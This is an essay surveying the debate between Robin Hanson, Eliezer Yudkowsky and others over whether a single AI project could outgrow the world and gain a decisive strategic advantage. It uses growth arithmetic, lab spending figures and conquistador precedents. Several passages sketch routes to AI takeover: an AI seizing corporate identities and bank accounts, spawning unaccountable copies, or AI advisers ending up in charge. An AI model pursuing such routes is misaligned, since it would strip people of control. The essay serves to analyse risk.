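# Distributed innovation and multipolar outcomes as objections to a single dominant AI project

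## What would it mean for one AI project to dominate the world?

People who write about the long-term future of artificial intelligence disagree about who would hold power once machines can do nearly all mental work better than humans. The first project to build such a machine might improve it so quickly that nobody else could keep up, and the project (or the machine itself) could then control the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom did most to develop the case that this is a serious possibility. The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known defender of the opposing view, that many firms and countries would advance more or less together, buying and copying one another's improvements, and none would get far enough ahead to dictate to the rest.

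### The debate and the people in it

Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and previously spent nine years as an AI researcher. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make very capable AI safe. In late 2008 they argued, in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, about whether a weak AI could make itself overwhelmingly powerful in a very short time, which they called "foom". Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on the strategic consequences of advanced AI, contributed guest posts about brain emulations, computer models of particular human brains.

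Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a free e-book of more than 700 pages, collects the posts, a transcript of the live debate and a long technical report by Yudkowsky.

Nick Bostrom (2014), a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, brought the subject to a much wider public with *Superintelligence*. The book has one chapter on whether a leading project would gain control of the world and another on what would happen if none did. Hanson read it at once and complained on Overcoming Bias that Bostrom had assumed, without argument, that a sudden takeover was likely enough to be worth studying. From September 2014 until the following spring, Katja Grace, an AI forecasting researcher, led an online reading group on the book for MIRI. For the week on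 world domination, *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014) included a dissenting note by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who doubted that a small group could get so far ahead. Hanson's own book on the future, *The Age of Em* (2016), describes an economy in which brain emulations do almost all the work.

### Having the power to dominate, and using it

In Bostrom's terms, a project has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The project has to be far ahead of its contemporaries. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, points out that a technology good enough to conquer the world of the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today.

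*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody can resist, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. It may contain any number of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. All versions can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

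Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. He named several routes to one, including the slow growth of international institutions, a reaction to some catastrophe, and a breakthrough in AI by one agency. Someone can therefore expect a singleton some day and still think that no AI project will seize the world.

A multipolar outcome is one in which no single agent ends up in control. Bostrom describes it as a society, after the arrival of superintelligence, "with multiple competing superintelligent agencies". He explains that under a singleton almost everything depends on what the singleton values, whereas in a multipolar world events also depend on how the parties interact. Economics, game theory and evolutionary theory offer some help in predicting those interactions.

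A decisive strategic advantage does not always lead to a singleton, because whoever has the advantage may choose not to use it. Bostrom's example is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949. Bostrom suggests that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or been in a position to get one. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike. The American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international agency would have taken charge of nuclear technology and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he could see that his side would be outvoted. The monopoly ended without a singleton forming.

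One member of Grace's reading group doubted that the bomb ever gave the United States a decisive advantage. The Soviet Union, on this view, had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would probably not have defeated it. Grace's remark is more relevant to AI. The United States was already a large fraction of the world, and no small group inside it could easily have used the bomb to take power for itself. The episode is a good enough example of a government holding back, but a poor model of a small team overtaking everyone else.

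Bostrom thinks a superintelligent machine would be less likely than a government to hold back from seizing power. States and people usually value each further gain less, so a state will not stake all its territory on a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold expansion. They are also unsure what seizing power would bring, and they have reason to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can later shut out the remaining twenty-five, so anyone who foresees this has a motive to leave the existing rules alone. Bostrom points out that a machine with a single set of goals would have no such factions, and that it might value resources without limit and see the consequences of its actions more clearly.

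This reasoning applies to a machine that acts as one agent on its own goals. If people still give the orders, the human restraints apply again, and much depends on who those people are. Bostrom distinguishes the size of the group that builds a system from the size of the group that controls it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators, but the American electorate, about a tenth of the world's adults, ultimately controlled it. "One project wins" can therefore mean that the winner is a laboratory, a large country, or a machine that people no longer control.

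### Doubling times and shares of the world

Much of the dispute depends on growth rates, which both sides often state as doubling times, meaning how long something takes to become twice as large. In a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson put the world economy's doubling time at fifteen years, or growth of a little under 5 percent a year.

Bostrom reports Hanson's estimate, based on historical data, that the human economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years under industry. (In Hanson's model, the world economy now takes longer than 6.3 years to double because it is still a mixture of farming and industry.) The move to farming shortened the doubling time by a factor of roughly 250, and the move to industry shortened it by a factor of roughly 140. Another change as large as the move to industry would shorten it to about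 sixteen days. The often-repeated idea that the economy might one day double every two weeks comes from this calculation.

An economy that doubles every two weeks doubles 26 times in a year, which makes it about 67 million times larger. An extrapolation from two earlier jumps is weak evidence for any particular number, and Bostrom places little weight on it.

A share is a different kind of quantity. Take a project that controls one thousandth of the world's economic resources, and suppose that the project and everyone else both double every two weeks. After a year the project is 67 million times larger, and it still controls one thousandth. Its share rises only if it grows faster than the others. Write *P* for the project's resources, *R* for those of the rest of the world, and *d*<sub>P</sub> and *d*<sub>R</sub> for their doubling times. Then after a time *t*

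*P*(*t*) / *R*(*t*) = *P*(0) / *R*(0) × 2<sup>(*t*/*d*<sub>P</sub> − *t*/*d*<sub>R</sub>)</sup>

and everything hangs on the difference in the exponent. To go from one thousandth of the world to parity with all the rest, the project needs about ten doublings that the rest does not match. If it doubles every year while the rest of the world takes fifteen years, that takes a little under eleven years. If it doubles every week, it takes ten weeks.

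Christiano made the same point in terms of money. In his note for Grace's reading group, he estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity, or about thirteen doublings, to outcompete the rest of the world. He added in the discussion that even then the team would have only a modest fraction of world output.

A reader objected that the bar was too high, since a project might need only enough to defeat the world's armies, or might steal what it could not produce. Christiano answered that a project could steal on this scale only if it were better at theft than everyone else, and that a firm that suddenly grew very rich was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with robbing the world. The objection still has some force, because a share of the economy is only a rough measure of power, and a small party with the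 right weapon could have power out of proportion to its income.

### Fast progress and local progress

The disagreement between Hanson and his opponents is easier to see if we separate how fast AI improves from whether the improvement stays inside one project or spreads across the world. The two questions are easy to confuse because speed affects the odds that improvement stays local. Bostrom treats them as distinct but related. If the climb from human level to far beyond it (the takeoff) takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably climb at the same time. But these timescales describe a single project, and the world as a whole can also speed up, so both fast and slow improvement can be either local or shared.

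Hanson calls progress that is both fast and local a "local explosion", in which one initially small project becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. On Overcoming Bias, he described a single machine, built with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, that at first usually loses to one ordinary person with ordinary tools but within something like weeks easily takes over the world. *The Age of Em* describes a similar scenario, in which a small team finds one big innovation in its AI's software architecture and this sets off the rapid growth. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) quoted the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*.

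Hanson opened the 2008 debate with a business version of this scenario, an imaginary company called UberTool. The company owns a set of tools for improving tools, keeps the main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

Fast progress can also be shared. For example, the whole economy could double every month as thousands of firms sell one another better software and machines. Grace pointed out that all the copies of an AI program might together far outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different owners would control different copies. She called this the usual outcome when a technology develops.

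A project that doubles in size every year while everyone else takes fifteen years to double is an example of slow and local progress. The world has a decade to notice, yet at the end the project is as large as all the others combined. Daniel Kokotajlo defended a possibility of this kind in his 2019 essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, where "soft" means gradual.

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote at Econlib (2013) that superintelligence, if it came at all, would come gradually and in a decentralized way. He doubted that it would come. He cited Hanson as an ally on how it would arrive, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

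Hanson's position is easy to mistake for Caplan's. On Overcoming Bias he granted that machines would probably become better than people at almost every mental task, that they "may greatly increase overall economic growth rates", and that the growth might be uneven. But he found it implausible that growth would be so uneven that one small project outgrows everybody else put together, because he thinks innovation comes from too many separate places. He had made the same distinction in 2008, when Yudkowsky objected to his forecast of an economy that doubles every month. Yudkowsky argued that this was far too slow if the next great innovation were an AI able to rewrite itself, and far too fast if it were a series of drugs that each added five points of IQ. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had so far discussed only growth rates and not "transition inequality", meaning how unequally the gains of such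 a change would fall.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than the heat of their exchange suggests. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and he took Yudkowsky to put it at more than 10 percent. A person could hold either figure and still think the event unlikely, but a tenfold difference in the odds of losing control of the world matters a lot when people are deciding what to work on. Hanson's figure covered only AI that programmers write themselves. He could see how brain emulations might bring a sudden gain, since an emulation that almost works is of little use to anyone.

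## Why did Robin Hanson think no single project could outgrow the world?

Hanson gave his reasons most compactly in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a post he wrote in 2014 after reading Bostrom's book. Hardly any of the reviews he had found mentioned what bothered him, so he explained his reasoning and asked readers to tell him what he was missing.

Hanson defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them. He thinks people do well across a wide range of tasks because evolution has filled the brain with good specialised parts, which he calls modules. Computers also work by combining modules, in their case software that programmers have accumulated over some seventy years. Improving an AI therefore means improving a module, adding a new one or finding a better way to combine them.

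1. A project that starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources can take over the world only if it grows much faster than the rest of the world.
2. To grow that much faster, it has to innovate faster than everyone else put together.
3. Everyone else is already trying as hard as they can to innovate.
4. A system that is good at a wide range of tasks, innovation included, needs thousands of good modules. A project of the size that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets cannot produce that many.
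5. A project can isolate itself so that nobody else builds on its improvements, but it then earns no revenue from them, and it needs revenue to grow.

Hanson meant this argument to apply to ordinary software. He treated brain emulations as a separate case because they might move a lot of existing intelligence from people to machines at once.

Bostrom pictures the takeoff as a rising curve for the project's system that crosses two flat lines. One line marks the ability of an ordinary adult with the information and tools now available in a rich country, and the other marks the combined ability of all humanity. Hanson objected to drawing these lines flat. An ordinary adult's tools include all the software on sale, so the lines stay flat only if the project sells nothing and nobody else improves much in the meantime. Grace noticed something similar about Bostrom's "crossover", the point after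 which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own efforts. Before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

Premise 3 matters because if governments and firms badly neglected research, a project that took it seriously could pull away from them. In the passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson grants that the world may spend too little on research, though "not vastly so". He adds that most economic progress does not come from basic research, that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work. One of Muehlhauser's readers complained that the works Hanson cites support much weaker claims than the ones he flatly asserts, and Muehlhauser agreed.

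Some people hope that a small project could get ahead by specialising in innovation itself. Hanson doubts that innovation is a subject in which anyone can specialise much, or that there is much useful theory about it left to find. To be much better at learning in general, a project would have to be better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning. He also considered feedback, in which better software helps people write still better software. If this works nearly as well outside the project as inside, everyone speeds up and the project gains little on the rest. (Yudkowsky rejected both the picture of intelligence as a heap of modules and the idea that outsiders would share the feedback.)

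Hanson argues that a project that isolates itself loses revenue. If the isolation also keeps out other people's improvements, the project has to match the whole world's output of ideas with its own staff and machines.

Hanson thinks superintelligence is the same sort of thing as industry, which sits in thousands of places, needs thousands of people to run it, and took thousands of inventions to create. He imagined someone in the year 1000 who knew that a thing called "industry" was coming, that it would be powerful, and that it had to do with iron and coal. That person might wrongly expect a blacksmith to forge an industry in his workshop, then wave it about in the city square and order everyone to bow.

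The comparison works well for invention but less well for ownership. Many people may contribute to an AI system, but the finished system is software, and whoever holds it can copy it and run it wherever there are computers. Nobody could have done that with Lancashire's industry. Having many inventors therefore does not guarantee many owners, so Hanson must also claim that inventors will usually sell access to what they make.

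In the same post he guessed that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", which now looks far too slow. None of the five premises strictly depends on that guess, but the guess and the premises both reflect his view of AI as a slow accumulation of modules.

### How many doublings?

Hanson's opening premise is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a project has a share *s* of the world's resources and everyone else has 1 − *s*. The project draws level with all the others combined after

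*n* = log<sub>2</sub>((1 − *s*) / *s*)

doublings that the others do not match. A team that spends 1 billion dollars a year in a world economy of about 80 trillion, roughly the position in 2014, has one 80,000th of the total, and *n* comes to a little over 16. To get there within a year, the team has to double about every three weeks. The world economy, if it takes fifteen years to double, manages only one fifteenth of a doubling in that year, so its growth hardly affects the sum.

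Leading AI laboratories are now far bigger than that. OpenAI expected to burn 45 billion dollars in cash in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), and to take in 35 billion in revenue, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). Together these imply spending of about 80 billion dollars. If world output in 2026 is roughly 120 trillion, OpenAI's spending is one part in 1,500 of it, and would have to double about ten and a half times to match it. An error of 10 trillion in world output would change this by about an eighth of a doubling. To catch up within a year, OpenAI would have to double about every five weeks.

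| Project | Rest of the world | Ratio | Doublings needed | Doubling time to finish in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team spending $1 billion, 2014 | $80 trillion a year | 80,000 | 16.3 | 3.2 weeks |
| OpenAI, spending about $80 billion, 2026 | $120 trillion a year | 1,500 | 10.6 | 4.9 weeks |

Starting more than fifty times closer therefore saves only about a third of the doublings. OpenAI expects nothing close to the growth needed to overtake the world in one year. For 2027, it forecasts $105 billion in revenue and a further $40 billion of cash burn, which implies that its spending will not quite double that year.

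The bigger budgets do more to weaken Hanson's claim that one project cannot make enough good modules. He was thinking of projects the size of those that built the first bombs and rockets. A company with a budget of 80 billion dollars a year can hire, buy and license on a larger scale, so its size alone no longer rules out broad ability.

The way the laboratories got so big, however, fits Hanson's view fairly well. In a 2016 comment on Muehlhauser's page, J Storrs Hall, who had written an earlier book on AI, predicted that once AI visibly worked, money and talent would pour in, as they had into aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris, and that the results would attract still more money. This is also a feedback loop, but it acts on the whole field, so several laboratories grow at once.

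Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has grown fast enough to make the arithmetic look less far-fetched. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports revenue of 16.3 billion dollars for the first half of 2026, up from 1.16 billion a year earlier. That is a fourteenfold rise, or one doubling about every fourteen weeks. If growth continued at that rate, Anthropic's revenue would equal the world's output in a little over three years.

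Anthropic's revenue cannot keep growing like that, because its customers cannot pay more than they have. The company also depends heavily on suppliers. In the second quarter it spent 5.6 billion dollars on computing out of revenue of 11.6 billion. It had signed contracts worth 630 billion for computing capacity and equipment, with partners including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, and had put only 482 million into capital equipment of its own in the half-year. A company in this position is growing inside the world economy, with the help of its customers and suppliers. By then 11,900 businesses were each paying it more than 100,000 dollars a year to use its systems, which is the kind of spread Hanson expected.

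Even so, the figures fit poorly with premise 2. Anthropic grew many times faster than the world economy by selling something that a great many people wanted, and it did not have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. Young companies often do this, though seldom on such a scale. Hanson's premise is much more convincing for the last few doublings, when a project has outgrown most of its customers and has to produce things for itself, than for the first few.

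### What would have to double?

Those last doublings would involve factories, power stations and robots as well as software. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, ends *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) with a sketch of how a single company might achieve them. The company would need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which would give it nearly all the world's capacity for mental work. It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up.

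The essay puts the world's productive capital at about 400 trillion dollars. If the company started with 1 trillion, a generous assumption, and its machines could copy themselves once a month, nine doublings in nine months would give it 512 trillion, enough to outgrow the world. But Forethought estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AI reached human level. Nine doublings would then take around nine years, while the monopoly might last only months or a few years. According to a later note in the essay, faster doubling is more plausible than it had seemed at first. The essay concludes that a company could conceivably outgrow the world but probably would not, partly because governments would have strong reasons to step in.

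All the sums so far assume that each party grows at a steady rate. Forethought's main argument drops this assumption. Once AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, and growth may get faster as the economy gets bigger. In the essay's simple model, output follows

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is the starting output and *k* is a constant. Differentiating gives a growth rate of *kY*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. If countries do not trade, the largest of them ends up with nearly everything. If they do trade, the largest trading bloc wins, and a country with a quarter of world output loses to the other three quarters.

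In this model, a party must start with more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest. Under this kind of acceleration, a small project would therefore fall further behind larger economies. Forethought thinks a superpower or an alliance could outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if its share rose as steeply as Britain's did in the industrial revolution, it would reach roughly 70 percent.

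Forethought takes Hanson's own objection most seriously, that others would copy the leader's technology. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad, at great cost to them. One reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the discussion site LessWrong thought copying would become less of a problem once AIs did all the research, because no human would know the secrets or be able to leak them. On that view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a lead of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

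### Would AI be an unusual technology?

Christiano reached a conclusion close to Hanson's without any theory of what intelligence consists of. In his guest post for Grace's reading group, he starts from the historical pattern that new technologies do not normally let a small group dominate the world. They spread everywhere, or in wartime they stay within one country or coalition.

Hanson expects a small group with better technology to do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the difference in size. He therefore expects larger groups to overtake it. Before that happens, the small group has usually sold or leased its technology. A technology is useful in proportion to the scale on which people can deploy it, and a small group can't deploy it widely by itself.

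War complicates this, because a sale may strengthen an enemy. Christiano replies that war also pushes people into coalitions, whose members share technology. The sharing widens until at most a handful of factions remain. Power is then much more concentrated than in peacetime, but the small group that made the discovery has long been part of a larger coalition.

Anyone who thinks AI will give one group a decisive strategic advantage has to explain why AI is an unusual technology. Christiano found one serious candidate explanation in Bostrom's book, an abrupt jump in productivity. He thought a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold jump, which he called conceivable but unlikely. He accepted that AI might be unusual in other ways, but thought nobody had yet explored them well enough to persuade a sceptic.

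Christiano's figure is less demanding than the sixteen doublings above because it takes the team only to 10 trillion dollars, about an eighth of the world economy in 2014. A laboratory that spends 80 billion dollars would need a jump of a little under 200-fold to reach the same fraction of today's economy. That is still enormous, and the laboratory would have to make the jump well before its rivals made a similar one. But it is about fifty times smaller than Christiano's figure, so his reason for thinking the event unlikely has weakened.

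History is also a little less reassuring than Christiano suggests. Industrial technology eventually spread around the world, but by then Britain's share of world output had risen eightfold, by Forethought's figures. Britain was a country of millions, so this supports Christiano's point about small groups, but it also shows that a technology can spread normally and still leave one country very powerful for a time.

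In the discussion under his post, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capabilities would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

### "Theft or innovation"

A project could gain resources by theft or conquest without producing anything, but much of this argument assumes that it must produce more than the rest of the world. The 2014 post discusses only innovation, but Hanson corrected this in *The Age of Em*. In the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, the small team's AI becomes more effective than everyone else combined at "key tasks of theft or innovation".

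Hanson also described the rest of the world, "including other AIs", as busy innovating, stealing and guarding against theft. His opening premise then became a claim that the project is better than all its competitors combined at acquiring resources by any mixture of means. He thought this made the scenario sound like a comic book plot, with a super-villain in a hidden laboratory.

In the reading group, diegocaleiro told Christiano that a project might need only to beat the world's armies, or could steal what it lacked. Theft alone could be enough in the long run, diegocaleiro argued, if the project stole faster than the world economy grew. For an economy of 80 trillion dollars that doubles every fifteen years, this means taking nearly 4 trillion a year. The reader suggested that an AI could take over a company's identity wherever that identity exists as code, in its signatures and bank accounts.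 It could also make altered copies of itself, so that nobody could hold the original responsible for what they did. Or it could behave like the Italian mafia, which runs legitimate businesses and controls part of the police while destroying the remaining officers' ability to work together.

The same reader pointed out a problem with measuring power by output. Someone who became 10,000 times better at building houses, but built only one for himself, would add nothing to measured economic output. A project that kept its best work for its own use could likewise become very capable while its sales stayed small.

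Christiano replied that such a project would have to be the world's best thief, and that a suddenly rich firm would probably lose its assets first. He also thought AI looked more suited to productive work than to war, which also needs large investments in people and equipment. He conceded that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world of 2014, because the world was completely unprepared, but he would be surprised if that were still true once human-level AI looked plausible.

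He also pointed out that a billion-dollar team that grew a thousandfold would still be smaller than the world's militaries. This answer has weakened more over time than his others. That team would spend 1 trillion dollars a year, and OpenAI would need fewer than four doublings to spend as much. Spending that much would not by itself give a company an army, and a government would notice if the company tried to buy one. But if the target is the world's armed forces instead of its whole economy, the leading laboratories are no longer hopelessly far away.

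Christiano himself worried most about a sudden change in what resources are worth. If the capacity to do AI research went overnight from a minor part of the world economy to nearly all of it, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent. In the terms used above, this is a jump of more than sixteen doublings, and the company would not have had to build or steal anything. Christiano thought this fairly unlikely, since the change would have to be both fast and unexpected, and he thought clearer communication would make it even less likely.

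Investors have since had plenty of warning of a revaluation. Dina reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and raised more than $100 billion. When people see a revaluation coming, they buy in beforehand, and many of them share the profits. But an ordinary shareholder in an AI company has no say in what its systems do.

### Cortés and the problem of allies

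Joshua Fox, another member of Grace's reading group, brought up the Spanish conquests in the Americas as examples of small forces taking over places far larger than themselves. At least twice, a few hundred men had defeated a large empire, so Fox did not think it was a fluke. Others answered that the Spaniards had succeeded through hostages and disease, and that many local rebels had joined them.

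Daniel Kokotajlo later turned the idea into an essay for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares three campaigns.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule, took the emperor hostage, and beat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. When he made his final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The Spaniards then broke their treaties with those allies and ruled the whole region.

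Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He invited himself to a meeting with the emperor, ambushed him and governed through him. The Spanish took another forty years to gain full control of the region. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. In some battles, his opponents had more cannons than he did.

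Kokotajlo thinks the Europeans' technology was better, but not by enough to explain what happened. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home. He thinks they would have lacked the skill in strategy and diplomacy that the conquistadors had picked up in earlier conquests. He infers that a small party can sometimes take over a large region with a tiny fraction of the region's resources, a moderate advantage in technology and cunning, and little knowledge of the place beforehand.

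In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk on the same subject, Kokotajlo said he had written the essay against a "simplistic model" of how takeovers work. Cortés went from 500 men to at least 80,000 in two years, more than seven doublings, and he got nearly all of them by recruiting existing armies. For AI, Kokotajlo imagines a war between two groups of people, only one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, and by the end the advisers are in charge.

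Several readers replied that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Matthew Barnett argued that smallpox and other infections from the Old World had destroyed these societies, and that a society that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command. On this view, the societies were already collapsing when the Spaniards conquered them. Kokotajlo answered that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90 percent, the Spaniards still faced enormous odds. Smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the capital, it killed his allies as well as his enemies, and it played no part in Afonso's victories. Barnett thought Afonso was a weak example because he took trading ports and did not conquer civilisations. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew it after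 reading three long histories of the conquests.

The dates support Kokotajlo's argument about the hostage-taking in Mexico. They support it less for the final siege, which came after smallpox had swept the country, and not at all for Peru, where the plague and the civil war began before Pizarro arrived.

The historian Matthew Restall raises a more basic difficulty in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2023), where he denies that small numbers of Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. Many thousands of Black and native allies fought alongside the conquistadors and vastly outnumbered them. Native people saw the conquest as a civil war of their own, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. Kokotajlo's own figures support this, putting the Spaniards at about 1% of the army that took the Aztec capital.

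The two accounts agree on a good deal, because Kokotajlo also attributes the victory to alliances. If Restall is right, the victory was mostly the work of local powers that used a few well-armed foreigners against an old enemy and then could not get rid of them. An AI project could repeat this only if some governments or armies wanted its help against others. It would not have to outgrow the world first, so on this point the precedent counts against Hanson's opening premise.

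The conquistadors' victories are a poorer precedent for a single winner, because they were won by several quarrelling conquerors rather than one agent in control of the world. Cortés was defying his superiors, Pizarro ended up fighting his fellow conquistadors, and Afonso's rivals at home had him demoted. Kokotajlo finds it astonishing that they won anyway, and expects AIs to coordinate at least as well while they compete. The Aztecs and Incas also had no conquistadors of their own, whereas in Hanson's scenario the defenders have other AIs on their side.

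Robert Clive may be a closer parallel to a modern company. In 1757 he defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey on behalf of the East India Company, after persuading the ruler's commander-in-chief to change sides, and the company later collected Bengal's taxes. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay on the EA Forum asked why small organisations don't take over weak countries like this today. The reader suggested that international law or a leading power might punish the attempt, and that it may not be very profitable. The threat of punishment only works while the states making it are stronger than the company.

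## Does AI progress come from a few large ideas or many small ones?

A small team can outgrow the rest of the world only if it discovers something that everyone else's combined research does not match in time. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether such a discovery is possible in AI. Hanson calls this issue lumpiness, meaning how far progress in a field comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones. If one discovery can be worth more than everyone else's work, the team that makes it may pull ahead, but no team of ordinary size can gather enough alone if ability consists of many details.

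*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the two men's predictions, quotes Hanson's guess that insights follow "something like a power law", with many of small scope and a few of large scope. How much the largest ideas matter then depends on the exponent α, where the fraction of ideas worth more than *x* falls off as *x*<sup>−α</sup>. As people find more ideas, the best single idea's share of the total value keeps shrinking if α is above 1, but remains sizeable if α is below 1. Hanson's argument works only if α is high. Yudkowsky thought AI might go from below human ability to above it with about ten insights, and perhaps with only one or two important ones.

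Lumpiness also affects how much warning people would get. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson considers a case where human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it will come from one sudden discovery, it has about a half-percent chance of arriving next year. If it needs thousands of small advances, it will take roughly two centuries, give or take 20 years, and everyone will see it coming.

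### Hanson's case for many small ideas

Hanson's broadest evidence comes from innovation in general. He told AI Impacts that citations are one of the best concrete measures of lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances. Citations are distributed in much the same way in every academic field, and the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small fraction of the total. He also recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the largest jumps were a small part of the overall gain. He added that big ideas usually need many small ones to make them work, which smooths progress further. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a lump, but he thought computing had produced lumps of that size for seventy years.

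Citations are a doubtful measure for this purpose. They count how often researchers mention an idea, but a system's performance can depend heavily on an idea that is widely used and rarely cited.

In the passage of *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson lists fifteen considerations against a local explosion. Three concern the history of AI. In sixty years of research, high-level architecture had mattered only modestly to system performance. Researchers proposed new architectures less and less often. Hardware progress also seemed to drive algorithmic progress, and he cites a report by Grace for this.

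Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records of progress in logic puzzles, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, industrial planning and machine learning. Most of the improvement was incremental and fairly smooth from year to year. Better algorithms contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. Chess programs gained about fifty points a year on the standard rating scale for four decades, and hardware seemed to account for about half of that. Go programs improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three decades.

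Grace's curves are good support for Hanson's claim that progress is gradual. They are weaker support for his claim that one source of progress drives the other, because two sources can contribute similar amounts without being linked in that way. The reader who complained to Muehlhauser that Hanson's sources were weaker than his assertions was right about this claim. A smooth average can also hide uneven progress. Programs that solve logic puzzles got 5 to 15 percent better each year, but Grace found that the gains on particular problems varied widely.

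Hanson thinks brains resemble ecosystems, bacteria, cities and economies, where the overall design matters less than having many good details. He wrote during his earlier debate with Yudkowsky that to master such a system, "you must master those details", and he returned to this theme in a 2014 post, *Irreducible Detail*.

Hanson uses the other seven considerations to answer people who see human intelligence as evidence for one powerful design. These people point out that humans can do many kinds of mental task, that humans outcompeted the other primates, that someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, and that human reasoning is full of biases that a better design might remove. Hanson replies that humans are bad at most mental tasks their ancestors had no use for. He regards many of the biases as useful adaptations to a complicated social life, and he expects very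 smart machines to have biases too. He attributes the link between test scores to the many separate modules that contribute to each task. Three of the seven considerations address the argument about other primates.

Hanson cites a 2012 paper on the link between test scores, *Fractionating Human Intelligence*, by Adam Hampshire and colleagues. They compared the scores of tens of thousands of people on a dozen online mental tests with brain scans of sixteen people. Different kinds of task drew on different brain networks, and they concluded that scores rise and fall together largely because most tests use several networks. This fits Hanson's explanation, but his argument requires thousands of modules, and the study found only a few networks.

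The last four considerations are the economic ones already described. None of the fifteen is decisive, and several describe only how AI and research had progressed up to 2016. A new kind of architecture could break with that history, and Yudkowsky thought evolution had already produced an example of such a break.

### Humans and chimpanzees

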